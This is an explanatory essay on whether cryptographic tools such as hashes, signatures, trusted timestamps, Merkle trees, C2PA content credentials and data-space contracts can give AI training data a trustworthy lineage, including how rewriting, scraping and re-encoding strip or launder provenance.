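# Cryptographic provenance for AI training data: can signed lineage survive scraping, re-encoding and synthetic copies?

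## What hashes, signatures and timestamps can prove about data

An AI model's training corpus is the collection of text, images or other data that its developer uses to train it. Most of this material comes from other sources, such as news sites, photo libraries, forums and, increasingly, the output of other AI models. Its lineage, or provenance, is the record of where each piece came from and what people and programs did to it before it entered the corpus. Browsers, banks and software publishers have long used cryptography to vouch for data. Whether the same tools can give a training corpus a trustworthy lineage depends on exactly what they prove, and they prove considerably less than the word "signed" suggests.

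Developers have practical reasons to want lineage. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, says that a model takes its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can alter the data can alter the model. Security researchers call this poisoning. Developers who have licensed only some texts also need to know which ones. The share of machine-made content is growing too, and in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic media eventually to outgrow authentic media. A developer who wants to limit how much of a corpus was written by other models first has to identify that material.

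Data often goes through many steps before it enters a training corpus, and several of them change its bytes. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article with a photograph, which its website shrinks to fit the page. Other sites copy both. Months later a crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, fetches some of those copies. The developer or a dataset supplier then extracts plain text from the HTML, resizes the image, filters out apparent spam, removes duplicates, and mixes the remainder with other sources in chosen proportions. If there are five copies of the article, removing duplicates leaves one, which may not be the copy with the best provenance record.

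### Hashes and bindings

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies widely used hash functions. One of them, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is a single word or a feature film. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full hashes give no indication that the inputs differ by only one letter.

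Saving one photograph as a JPEG at 95 per cent quality and again at 90 produces two files that hardly anyone could tell apart on a screen. Their hashes are unrelated, because the hash function works on the bytes in each file, and those bytes differ. Editing the caption in a file's metadata also produces an unrelated hash, even though it leaves every pixel unchanged.

A hash is good evidence because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or work backwards from a chosen hash to an input that produces it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) lists both properties. So if a hash recorded last year matches the file's hash today, the file is the same for all practical purposes. If the hashes don't match, the file is different, but they don't show whether it differs by one pixel or entirely.

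A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, which is a problem for media because they often change format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with a standard for attaching signed provenance statements to media files, therefore distinguishes two ways of tying a statement to a file. A hard binding uses a cryptographic hash, so it no longer matches if the file is re-encoded. A soft binding uses either a perceptual fingerprint, which a program computes from what the picture looks like, or a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the pixels. Both can survive a change of resolution or format, and both can lead someone back to a provenance record that has been separated from the file, as long as a database holds a copy of the record.

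Fingerprint matches are uncertain because two different pictures can share a fingerprint. Young and colleagues recommend that a person check possible matches. The C2PA standard forbids using a soft binding, such as a fingerprint, in place of a hard one.

### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A hash doesn't prove who recorded it, and an attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures address this with a pair of mathematically linked long numbers: a public key, which the signer publishes, and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. To sign a file, a program typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can verify the signature by hashing the file again and running a calculation on that hash, the signature and the public key. The check passes only if the file is byte for byte what the holder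 of the private key signed. Verification needs no secret, so a stranger can do it years later, and the signer cannot easily deny having signed.

Checking a signature does not establish who owns the key. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a small file that states who owns a given public key. It is signed by a certification authority, an organisation the verifier already trusts. The verifier then relies on the authority to check the owner's identity properly and on the owner to keep the private key secret.

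When a signing key is lost or stolen, the authority can revoke its certificate, which means announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. Revocation helps only verifiers who check for it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a critical security analysis of the C2PA standard, describes how a tester got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still showed the signature as valid and another showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns.

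Signatures can also become less secure over time. The signature algorithms in NIST's 2023 standard would probably not withstand a large quantum computer, and NSA advises developers to sign training data with quantum-resistant ones. That seems sensible for a corpus whose origins may be examined in court in fifteen years.

### Trusted timestamps

A signer can put any date on a file, so a trusted timestamp takes the date from a third party. Most such services follow the protocol in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The requester sends a hash of the file to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back. The authority never sees the file, and the protocol forbids it to examine the hash, beyond checking the length, or to name the requester in the timestamp.

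The authority therefore vouches only that something with this hash existed by this moment, not for where it came from. Someone who downloads a pirated novel can have it timestamped, and if the novelist never timestamped it, the downloader will hold the only timestamp.

Timestamps are still useful. If one shows that a signature existed before the authority revoked the certificate, a verifier can keep accepting that signature instead of rejecting it along with the key. Timestamps can also rule out some sources of a text. If its hash was timestamped in 2015, the text cannot be the output of a model built in 2023.

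### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets a developer sign or timestamp a single hash instead of a billion separate files. A program hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process with the results until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the developer to that collection, because changing any item would change the root and create a mismatch that others can detect.

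A verifier can confirm that one item belongs to the collection without seeing the others. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a design by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, gives an example using a tree with seven items. The proof for the first item consists of three hashes: one for its neighbour, one for the next pair along, and one for the three items in the other branch. The verifier hashes the item, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

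Doubling the collection adds one hash to the proof. A billion is just under 2 to the power of 30, so a proof for a collection of a billion items needs about 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A similar proof, of at most 31 hashes at that size, shows that a log still contains every entry of an earlier version, in the same order. Outsiders can use it to catch a log-keeper who deletes or rewrites old entries. A dishonest keeper can still show different versions of the log to different people, and Laurie and colleagues accept that users must for now treat each log as a trusted party. Short proofs in a tree of this kind can also show only that an entry is present. A novelist who wants evidence that a corpus does *not* contain her book needs the full list of hashes, and even then she would miss a copy with different line breaks.

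### Four claims that people run together

Suppose a picture agency signs a folder of 10,000 photographs, along with a note on where they came from, and sells it to an AI developer. The developer checks the signature and it verifies. It is tempting to treat all of the following as settled:

- The bytes are unchanged since the signing.
- The agency signed them.
- The history in the note is complete.
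- The photographs show what they seem to show, and people took them.

The signature supports the claim about the bytes, but only for the bytes it covers. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location data outside the protected part of the file, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one such picture without breaking the signature. The signature also supports the claim that the agency signed, as long as the certificate is sound and the agency has kept its key secret. It does not show that the agency took any of the pictures.

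Completeness is harder to prove, because a signature covers only what the signer chose to include. If a contractor ran half the pictures through an AI upscaler before the agency bought them and didn't mention it, the folder would still verify. NSA recommends that whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version, and that organisations keep a signed, append-only record of all changes. Such a record makes it hard to remove an entry unnoticed, but it can't show that a step was never entered.

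No hash or signature can show that content is true. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that validated provenance does not prove content true, and that everything depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "authenticity". The glossary in C2PA's May 2025 technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines it in terms of facts that a cryptographic check can show have not been tampered with. Golaszewski and colleagues use the same word for whether content truthfully represents real events. A buyer who reads "authentic" on a dataset in the second sense will believe the seller promised far more than a signature can prove.

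### Laundering

Laundering is any step, careless or deliberate, that keeps content usable for training but removes, replaces or falsifies the record of its origin. It takes three forms.

The easiest way to break signed lineage is to strip the record. Signed metadata is usually stored inside the file, so taking a screenshot or converting the format removes it, even if nobody intends to. Text is the most vulnerable. According to Young and colleagues, signed metadata suits only text in formats that have room for it, such as PDFs and Office documents, and extracting the plain text for training discards it. A newer version of the C2PA specification allows the record to be hidden in plain text as invisible characters, but a routine cleaning script can delete them.

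Provenance tools let signers attach statements to existing media, so that an archive, for example, can vouch for its old photographs. A stranger can also use them to sign an image stripped of its provenance data as their own work. The new signature passes every mathematical check because the stranger did sign those bytes. To discover that the claim of authorship is false, a verifier needs evidence from outside the file, such as an earlier signed copy.

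In the last form, a model rewrites the text or redraws the picture, and the developer trains on the new version. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) use "laundering" for this form alone and measure how well it hides the original. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2, Meta's open language model, on Wikipedia articles and another on versions of the same articles that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style with vivid imagery. They then ran five standard detection tests, which feed the original articles to the model and look for signs of memorisation, such as unusually confident predictions.

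Each test's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text the model never saw. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The five tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the model trained on the originals, and between 0.52 and 0.60 on the model trained on the rewrites. The drop is striking, although the near-perfect scores are probably inflated because fine-tuning tends to leave a stronger imprint than one pass through an enormous corpus.

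Li and colleagues also built a countermeasure that estimates how the launderer rewrote the text. It tests 23 broad kinds of writing, from lyrics to instructions, to find which openings the model continues with the most confidence. It then refines the best candidate, rewrites the originals in that style and runs the usual tests on the result. This strengthened the detection signal across three families of models. The evidence is still statistical, and the method works only for someone who already suspects a particular model and has comparable texts that were certainly not in its training data. A signature on the original articles would not have helped, because it covers exact bytes and rewriting changes them.

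A missing signature is weak evidence that one was stripped, because most data was never signed, and C2PA describes adoption of its own standard as opt-in. Suppose, for illustration, that publishers sign 10,000 of every million images, and that copying and conversion strip 90 per cent of those signatures. A crawler that fetches the million then finds 999,000 unsigned images, of which 9,000, or about 0.9 per cent, once had a signature. A developer who rejected every unsigned file would reject nearly the whole web. But if two parties have agreed beforehand that every file must arrive signed, a single unsigned file is a fault, and software can reject it on arrival.

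## Signed exchange between known partners

Signed lineage is most likely to work when a company buys data from a supplier it knows, because the two can agree on keys, file formats and penalties before any data moves. Researchers call an ambitious version of this arrangement sovereign data exchange, in which an organisation shares data with others and, though this is harder, keeps the right to decide who uses it and for what.

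### What worries organisations that share data

*Mitigating Sovereign Data Exchange Challenges* (Schmidt, Munilla Garrido and colleagues, 2022) examines what holds organisations back from such exchange and which technologies might help. It covers privacy-enhancing technologies, which hide or blur sensitive data, and authenticity-enhancing technologies (AETs), which help the parties judge whether data is authentic and unaltered, although some tools do both.

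The team searched three academic databases in April 2021 for variants of "data sovereign", kept 14 of the 205 results and found two more papers by checking reference lists. They also interviewed six project managers and researchers, four of them by email. They identified 13 challenges from these 22 sources, including conflicting national laws and the cost of computation.

Control over what recipients do with the data came up most often, in seven of the papers and all six interviews. Ten sources mentioned privacy, seven mentioned provenance, and only three mentioned auditability, the ability to prove that someone followed the rules. The search term probably skewed these counts of mentions, since anyone writing about data sovereignty is likely to mention control. The interviewees also came from the same field, so their agreement on control is weaker evidence than it looks.

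Schmidt and colleagues then assessed 16 technologies. Each researcher independently judged whether a technology addressed each challenge, fully or in part, and the team settled the ratings by discussion. They concluded that distributed ledgers, verifiable credentials and zero-knowledge proofs fully addressed provenance. A distributed ledger is a database that many computers hold in identical copies, so that no single party can rewrite it unnoticed. A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims about a person, an organisation or a dataset. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The scheme does not list digital signatures separately and includes them mainly as a component of verifiable credentials.

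The mapping is the researchers' informed opinion. They did not deploy the technologies to produce it or test whether practitioners could use it. A full mark for provenance means they thought a tool addressed the problem in theory and in technique, but it does not measure how well. They also noticed that detailed logs help to establish where data came from but expose who dealt with whom, which can make organisations less willing to share data at all.

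### Data spaces

Schmidt and colleagues wrote that no system for this kind of exchange was in productive use. Since then, European organisations in particular have worked hard on data spaces, which are governed networks where identified members exchange data under agreed rules. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), an industry body, writes much of the guidance. IDSA's *Knowledge Base* (2026) describes a set-up in which a governance authority makes and enforces the rules, and each member runs a connector, a program that publishes offers and negotiates contracts on the member's behalf. The data travels directly between the two members on a private channel, and the data space handles only descriptions, identity claims and contracts.

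Two specifications from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, cover most of the technical requirements. The Dataspace Protocol handles catalogues, contracts and transfer control, and the Decentralized Claims Protocol handles identity. Both are new. In March 2025, *Designing Data Spaces* (Martella, Martella and Longo, 2025) surveyed the European initiatives and found no universal, mature and stable set of specifications. The Dataspace Protocol had its first full release that July. By September 2026, according to IDSA's *Standardization is shaping the future of data spaces* (2026), both protocols had reached the balloting stage as international standards, with publication expected late in the year.

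### One transfer, step by step

A pump manufacturer might sell vibration readings to an AI developer, who will train a model to predict breakdowns. Both belong to the same data space.

The companies first identify themselves. An issuer that both trust, perhaps the governance authority, has checked each company's registration and signed a verifiable credential stating its legal name and membership. When the manufacturer's connector presents its credential, the developer's connector checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the manufacturer holds the matching private key, since otherwise anyone could present a copy. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Decentralized Claims Protocol* sets out how members request, store and present these credentials. Members may leave or misbehave, so issuers need a way to withdraw credentials. iSHARE, a data-sharing framework, has issuers publish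 a status list, a string of bits in which each credential has its own position.

The manufacturer next describes the dataset in the catalogue (pumps, months, sensors and units) and attaches an offer containing a usage policy. Participants in data spaces write these policies in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a machine-readable format for permissions, prohibitions and duties. IDSA's *Enhancing data protection with usage control* gives examples such as limiting data to research use or requiring the recipient to delete it after use. Our manufacturer allows training of fault-prediction models, forbids resale and requires the raw readings to be deleted within two years.

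As an extra precaution, it also builds a Merkle tree over the files, writes the root into the description and signs the whole. The negotiation rules in IDSA's *Specification*, an older version of the protocol text, require an agreement to contain a timestamp, identifiers for the two parties and the identifier of the dataset, but not a hash of the data. The identifier names the dataset without fixing its bytes, so a supplier could swap the files and keep the same identifier. Including the Merkle root in the contract would make a swap detectable.

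The connectors then negotiate a contract. The developer requests one, the manufacturer may make a counteroffer, and the developer accepts. The manufacturer sends the complete agreement, the developer confirms it, and the manufacturer then confirms, at which point the data becomes available. Both sides track the stage of the negotiation. If their records differ, the negotiation ends and they have to start a new one.

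IDSA's definitions differ on whether this agreement is signed. In its *Terminology*, which is also an older text, an agreement is a policy that both participants have signed. In IDSA's 2026 glossary, which follows a draft international standard, it is only a policy that they have agreed on. Companies that may need the contract in court would do well to sign it explicitly. ASCS, an association for automotive simulation, specifies a process that turns the finished contract into a signed credential, timestamps it and stores it in a blockchain registry. The recipient gets access only if both the credential and the registry entry are valid.

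The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Protocol* specifies that delivery happens outside the protocol, so the developer rebuilds the tree from the files that arrive and compares its root with the one in the contract. If the roots match, the developer signs a receipt with the root, the contract number and the time, and sends it to the manufacturer. Neither company can then plausibly claim that the delivery contained different files.

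IDSA's architecture used to include a central clearing house to keep receipts of exchanges. Steinbuss (2025), in *From Clearing House to Observer*, announced that the association had replaced it with an "observer", a role that either trading party can fill. *Provenance & Traceability*, part of version 2.0 of the EU Data Spaces Support Centre's blueprint for data spaces, describes both parties keeping records and an auditor comparing them. This would expose a company that rewrote its own log, but not two companies that had agreed on the same false records. A trusted timestamp on each receipt would at least stop them from inventing those records years later.

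Logging is also the least settled part of the design. Version 2.0 of the blueprint had no generic specification for services that store such records. Gaia-X's *Data Access Logging*, from another European initiative, left the details to its next version. In January 2026, the roadmap for the European Commission's own data-space software still listed dataset lineage and auditing as planned features (Maréchal, 2026, *Innsbruck release roadmap items*). Two companies that want a signed receipt today therefore have to design much of it themselves.

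Within these bounds, though, the chain is strong. The developer needs to trust only a few keys, and it learned whose they were before the first file arrived. An unsigned file or a wrong hash is a breach of contract, and the developer knows whom to contact. This depends mostly on the two parties knowing each other and having something to lose, and hardly at all on sophisticated cryptography.

### Beyond the two ends of the chain

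After the receipt, the developer converts the files to another format, cuts the readings from 1,000 a second to 100, removes readings from pumps with faulty sensors and combines the rest with records from four other suppliers. The manufacturer's signature remains valid for the original files, but none of the resulting files matches a hash in the manufacturer's description. The lineage can continue only if the developer signs a record of each step in its own pipeline. If an employee instead puts the converted readings on a public website, they arrive without the description, contract or policy, and a stranger who trains on them has no reason to suspect that any existed.

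The usage policy does not prevent this. Software can read an ODRL policy and refuse forbidden operations, but it runs on the developer's machines, where an administrator can usually copy the files out. Schmidt and colleagues identify this loss of control after exchange as the core of their most-cited challenge. IDSA tells members to act in good faith but verify, and to stop sharing with partners who break agreements. That deters only violations that are discovered, and it is hard to verify that a partner has deleted a file rather than hidden it. In September 2026, IDSA still counted usage control policies among the persistent gaps in the standards.

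Suppliers can avoid handing over their data by using federated learning, which Schmidt and colleagues suggest for this purpose. Each supplier trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. The developer can then no longer freely inspect, filter and deduplicate the manufacturer's readings. That limitation seems tolerable for a pump model, but it would be much harder to accept for a general language model, whose developers put a great deal of effort into cleaning text.

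*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) points out that a signature does not guarantee that the provider has sufficient rights to the data.

A valid signature doesn't show that a supplier has described its data truthfully, which is easier to see with text than with pump vibration readings. A supplier could scrape two million posts from repair forums, remove the usernames, describe the result as troubleshooting advice by its own technicians, and sign it. Its credential would be genuine, the hashes would match and the receipt would be in order, so no check in the transfer would detect the false description. To notice it, the developer would have to search the web for sentences from the dataset or ask to see the technicians' contracts. The signature would still be excellent evidence of who sold the misdescribed posts, which is useful if the contract includes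 a warranty. Even the pump readings may be open to dispute, since the factories that run the pumps could have their own claims to the data.

The Data Spaces Support Centre lists evidence that a supplier has respected everyone's data rights as a separate kind of provenance evidence, alongside ownership, custody and location. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *Trusted data transactions* (2025), likewise has separate clauses for data rights and for provenance and lineage, but someone still has to gather and judge the evidence.

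### The Data Credit Guarantee Organization

Mano and colleagues would give that job to a new institution, the Data Credit Guarantee Organization (DCGO), independent of both buyer and seller. It would certify four things: that the parties exist and have authority to trade, that the delivered data matches the original, which uses the supplier permits, and that a traceable history exists. None of these substitutes for another, since the licence for unaltered data from a legitimate supplier may still not allow AI training. Data and money would move through existing markets rather than through the DCGO. These markets would all accept the same certificate, so a supplier would not have to repeat the checks in each one. Common rules would govern how to revoke or correct a certificate and who is responsible in a dispute. Japan's Cabinet Office has adopted a project to build the system in fiscal year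 2026.

The plan offers less than its name suggests. The organisation would be responsible for the checking, but it would not guarantee that content is correct, and Mano and colleagues say that compensation for losses is not the core of the proposal. A buyer who wants money back after a bad purchase would still need a contract with the seller, or insurance.

They simulated a market of 100 sellers and 200 buyers to find out when the DCGO would be worth its fee, running the simulation 30 times for 300 rounds each. In the default market, 30 per cent of sellers always cheat. Good data is worth 1 to a buyer, fraudulent data costs the buyer 2, and the price is 0.4. Buyers notice fraudulent data only 30 per cent of the time, and blacklisted sellers can return under new names. The DCGO charges buyers 0.05 per trade. It verifies sellers' identities, shares records of fraud among all buyers and blocks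 90 per cent of fraudulent sales.

Without a certifier, a buyer's average return per purchase is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 = −0.3. About three-quarters of buyers in the model keep buying despite this loss because they notice only 30 per cent of the fraud. A buyer gives up when the perceived fraud rate passes (1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 + 2), or 20 per cent, but buyers perceive a rate of around 9 per cent and believe their purchases are worthwhile. Active trading in a data market is therefore poor evidence that the data is good.

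Mano and colleagues also removed the organisation's functions one at a time:

| Market | Buyer's average payoff per round | Fraudulent share of purchases | Buyers harmed per cheat in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | −0.21 | 29.7% | 1.9 |
| Full DCGO | +0.54 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| DCGO without identity checks | +0.48 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| DCGO without checks before sale | +0.51 | 1.4% | 3.0 |

The full version nearly reaches the highest payoff possible after the fee, which is 0.55. Without identity checks, excluded cheats come back, and the payoff would fall to 0.30 if they all did. Without checks before sale, few cheats remain, but each does more damage because a data seller can supply any number of buyers at once. The certifier made buyers worse off only when at most a tenth of sellers cheated and the fee was 0.2 or more.

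In a second simulation, sellers chose whether to join the organisation, and certified data carried a price premium of 0.10. Typically 68 per cent of honest sellers joined. They earned an average profit of 0.99 a round, compared with 0.40 in a market without the organisation, while honest sellers who stayed out earned 0.03. Once buyers preferred certified data, the organisation could quadruple its fee without losing members, even though members then earned slightly less than if it had never existed. Small archives and new suppliers have reason to worry about such an increase, and Mano and colleagues conclude that the fee needs outside restraint.

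None of these numbers comes from a real market, and the paper claims only to show which factors matter and in which direction. I think the model also leaves out the most troublesome case for training data, in which scraped text with a false description could get past the certifier and go unnoticed by every buyer for years. In the model, the accuracy of the check before sale has almost no effect on the buyer's payoff, presumably because buyers who notice fraud report it and the seller is then permanently excluded. The reported tests vary such settings one at a time, so they don't cover the case where the certifier and the buyers both miss the fraud.

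The simulation leaves out permitted uses, because breaches of them happen after the purchase. It also leaves out trade across several markets, although the proposal's main attraction is a certificate that counts everywhere. Two of the three authors have a stake in the idea. Mano works for EverySense Japan, which runs a data marketplace, and Sugiyama works for the Data Society Alliance, which has promoted the organisation. Planned demonstrations should supply real fraud rates and certification costs.

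### Data spaces as a source of training data

The European Language Data Space, a European Commission initiative, is probably the closest existing match to a data space for language-model corpora. It authenticates its members, lists their language data in a central catalogue and has a prototype invoicing module for suppliers who want to charge a licence fee. In its first three years it vetted and admitted 48 organisations, 26 of them from industry and 11 from academia. The Commission promotes it for sharing language resources in general, and model training is one possible use of those resources.

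Industrial data spaces are closer to the pump example. Mano and colleagues describe how members of Catena-X, which serves the car industry, exchange data directly through their connectors and negotiate the conditions of use as policies. Data of this kind suits specialised models. It is hard to find evidence that developers of large general models get much of their material from any data space. 48 organisations is also very few compared with the millions of websites in a large crawl, whose owners have never exchanged keys or contracts with the developer.

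## A signed photograph collected from the web

A crawler has no contract with the sites it visits, so evidence of a photograph's origin must be stored in the file or at least be traceable from it. C2PA's standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, is meant to make this possible. Suppose a press photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, crops the picture in Photoshop and sends it to a newspaper. The newspaper publishes it online, and some months later a crawler collects it for an AI developer's image corpus.

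### What the camera and the editor sign

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a manifest into the image file. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the picture, such as the camera model. The claim connects them to the signer, and the signature makes any later change to the assertions detectable.

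The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion, and every manifest must include two of them. One lists actions, and for the photograph of the flooded street its only entry is "created". The other is the hard binding to the picture's bytes.

When the photographer opens the file in Photoshop, the program checks the camera's manifest and keeps it as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for anything that went into the current file. The camera's picture is a parent ingredient. A sky pasted in from another photograph would be a component, and a prompt typed into an AI tool would be an input. Photoshop records the actions "opened" and "edited", hashes the cropped picture and signs a new manifest with Adobe's certificate. According to a C2PA announcement, each action can have its own AI marker, so one file can show that a human made the original and AI retouched it later.

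Anyone who receives the cropped file can verify both signatures. They can't recheck the camera's hash, because the uncropped picture is gone, so they have to rely on Photoshop's signed note that the check passed. A developer who wants to know that the photo of the flooded street came from a camera therefore has to trust Adobe's software as well as the camera maker.

The history can also have gaps. Someone may change a file with a program that ignores the C2PA standard, and another program may then sign a new manifest. C2PA accepts this and holds that a verifier can still trust the file based on its latest signer. A valid manifest in a corpus may therefore cover only the later part of a picture's history.

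Verifiers use the C2PA Trust List, which names the certification authorities that meet the coalition's requirements, to decide which signers to trust. The software engineer Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the list in mid-2026 (*C2PA only works if everything is signed*). A developer could review a list that short by hand and drop any entry it doubted.

The certificates identify products, though, not photographers. EIDR's slide deck *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* explains that the coalition removed all means of identifying people and organisations from its specification. A spin-off, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now develops an optional assertion for naming them. Without it, the manifest on the flooded street picture shows the developer that a certain make of camera and an Adobe program handled the image, but not whom to ask for a licence.

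### What survives publication

The newspaper's website probably serves an altered copy of the photographer's file. Many sites pass pictures through a content delivery network, a set of servers that resizes and recompresses them for each reader, and this often discards embedded metadata.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, checks every month how many news photographs carry provenance metadata. Its crawler examines the lead photograph of up to 20 recent articles on each news site. On 1 November 2026, it analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers (IPTC, *Metawatch*, 2026). Only 0.54 per cent, or about 40 images, had a C2PA manifest. Ordinary IPTC metadata, the unsigned captions and credits that picture agencies have used for decades, appeared in 9.9 per cent, and 377 of the publishers had none.

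In July, the crawler found 15 signed images among 6,845. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists OpenAI as the signer of six, IPTC of four, Adobe of three and the design company Canva of two. All four of IPTC's were on its own website. No camera maker had signed any, although the three signed by Adobe could contain an earlier manifest from a camera. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation. One of the other two had an expired certificate, and the other had changed after signing. IPTC says this kind of change typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image.

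Such a crawl can't show whether a publisher stripped an image's manifest or the image never had one. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) notes this limit and explains that lead photographs are the images most likely to keep their credits. A developer who collects thumbnails and pictures from further down the page should expect fewer credits. The share of editorial images with no embedded metadata rose from 80 per cent in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG to 89.3 per cent in IPTC's comparable figure for September 2026. Publishers can fix this if they want to. At USA Today, the share of images with credits rose from zero in 2019 to 95 per cent in 2026.

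If readers share the photograph of the flooded street on social media, the platform processes it again. Two recent audits used AI-generated files to test what platforms do with provenance signals. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in early 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 files with ten tools, uploaded them on 21 September and checked for labels 24 hours later.

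| Platform | Labelled as AI, Indicator, March 2026 | Labelled as AI, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram's jump is probably partly due to the different mix of files, since Indicator found that results depended on the tool and even on the device used for the upload. In September, the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads, which is harder to excuse because 15 of the 17 files carried a standard signal that free tools could read.

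A platform can also label a post without preserving its manifest. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. TikTok consistently added its own signals, including C2PA data, to the files it had labelled, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. Otherwise, the label appeared on the platform but not in the downloaded file. The researchers recovered labels for a larger sample from page code and post metadata. A crawler could save these too, but one that keeps only the image file will lose them.

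Neither audit used a camera photograph. But a photograph's manifest sits in the same part of the file as an AI image's, so there is little reason to expect platforms to treat it better.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA uses soft bindings to recover manifests that have been stripped from files. If the photographer's software has deposited a copy of the manifest in an online repository, a developer who later finds the flooded-street photograph without its manifest can use the picture's watermark or fingerprint to look it up. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a watermark holds less information than a manifest but can survive long enough to reconnect the picture with it.

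The September uploads offer some support. The signals that survived on the platforms were the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can detect, and Google's tool looks for its SynthID watermark. This shows that a hidden signal can outlast metadata on a social network. However, those tools identify AI output, and the test did not involve retrieving any manifests, so it does not show whether a repository would have had the right one.

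A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one that stayed in its file. Its hard binding is a hash of the bytes Photoshop exported, and it no longer matches because the delivery network has changed those bytes. The developer learns that somebody signed a similar-looking picture, but can't tell from the hash whether the copy was only resized or was edited to add another car in the water.

If a fingerprint lookup attached the wrong history to one picture in a million, a billion pictures would yield 1,000 wrong histories, not counting those caused by attacks on fingerprints. A developer who uses matches to remove pictures whose creators refused training loses one picture for each false match, and so can accept doubtful matches. But if the developer treats a match as evidence of a licence, each error may be an infringement.

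### Permission to train

Photographers can use a manifest to say whether AI developers may train on their work. The training and data mining assertion lists kinds of use, such as data mining and training generative models, and marks each as allowed, not allowed or subject to conditions. Version 1.3 of the C2PA standard included this assertion, but version 2.0, released in January 2024, did not. In *Minutes of the W3C CG meeting of 25th Jan*, a mailing-list exchange, Le Meur pressed an Adobe employee about where it had gone and received a link to a separate draft on creator assertions. In January 2026, after a European Union survey referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", C2PA (2026) replied that its specification contains no such standard assertion and that the subject is out of scope, although third parties may add their own.

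The standard doesn't require crawlers to read the assertion, so any duty to do so must come from elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright, including machine-readable refusals of text and data mining. Companies that signed the accompanying Code of Practice have promised to obey robots.txt, the file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers may visit. According to a document published by the European Parliament (2026), they have also promised to comply with other appropriate protocols adopted by international or European standards bodies, or identified through an EU-level process.

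That process is slow. The European Commission's consultation closed on 9 January 2026 and was meant to lead to an agreed list of protocols, which the Commission will review at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Interested parties discussed the candidates at a workshop on 2 June, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The Parliament's July document describes the work as still under way. Until the list appears, it is hard to point to a rule that names the CAWG assertion and requires crawlers to obey it.

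Some technology companies would prefer to keep it off the list. *Copyright & AI*, from the industry policy site Project DisCo, argues that metadata inside individual files is a poor way to express refusals because people can alter it, websites routinely strip it and it cannot reliably reflect ownership. IPTC's figures support the claim about stripping. The claim about ownership also has force, since a stranger could sign a copy of the flooded street and mark it as free for training. A further, practical objection is that a crawler has to fetch and parse a picture to find the assertion, whereas it can read robots.txt before it downloads anything.

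A robots.txt file applies only to the website that publishes it. If the newspaper refuses AI crawlers and a blog that copied the photograph doesn't, the newspaper's refusal has no effect on the blog's copy. A statement inside the image file is one of the few kinds that could stay with the copy. It is probably sensible for a developer to treat refusals and permissions differently. Honouring a refusal means losing only one picture, so it hardly matters who signed it, but a permission is worth acting on only if the signer can show a right to give it. The developer also has to read the assertion when the image is collected and store the result separately, because ordinary dataset tools re-encode images, which can remove the assertion.

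### Whether C2PA is an international standard

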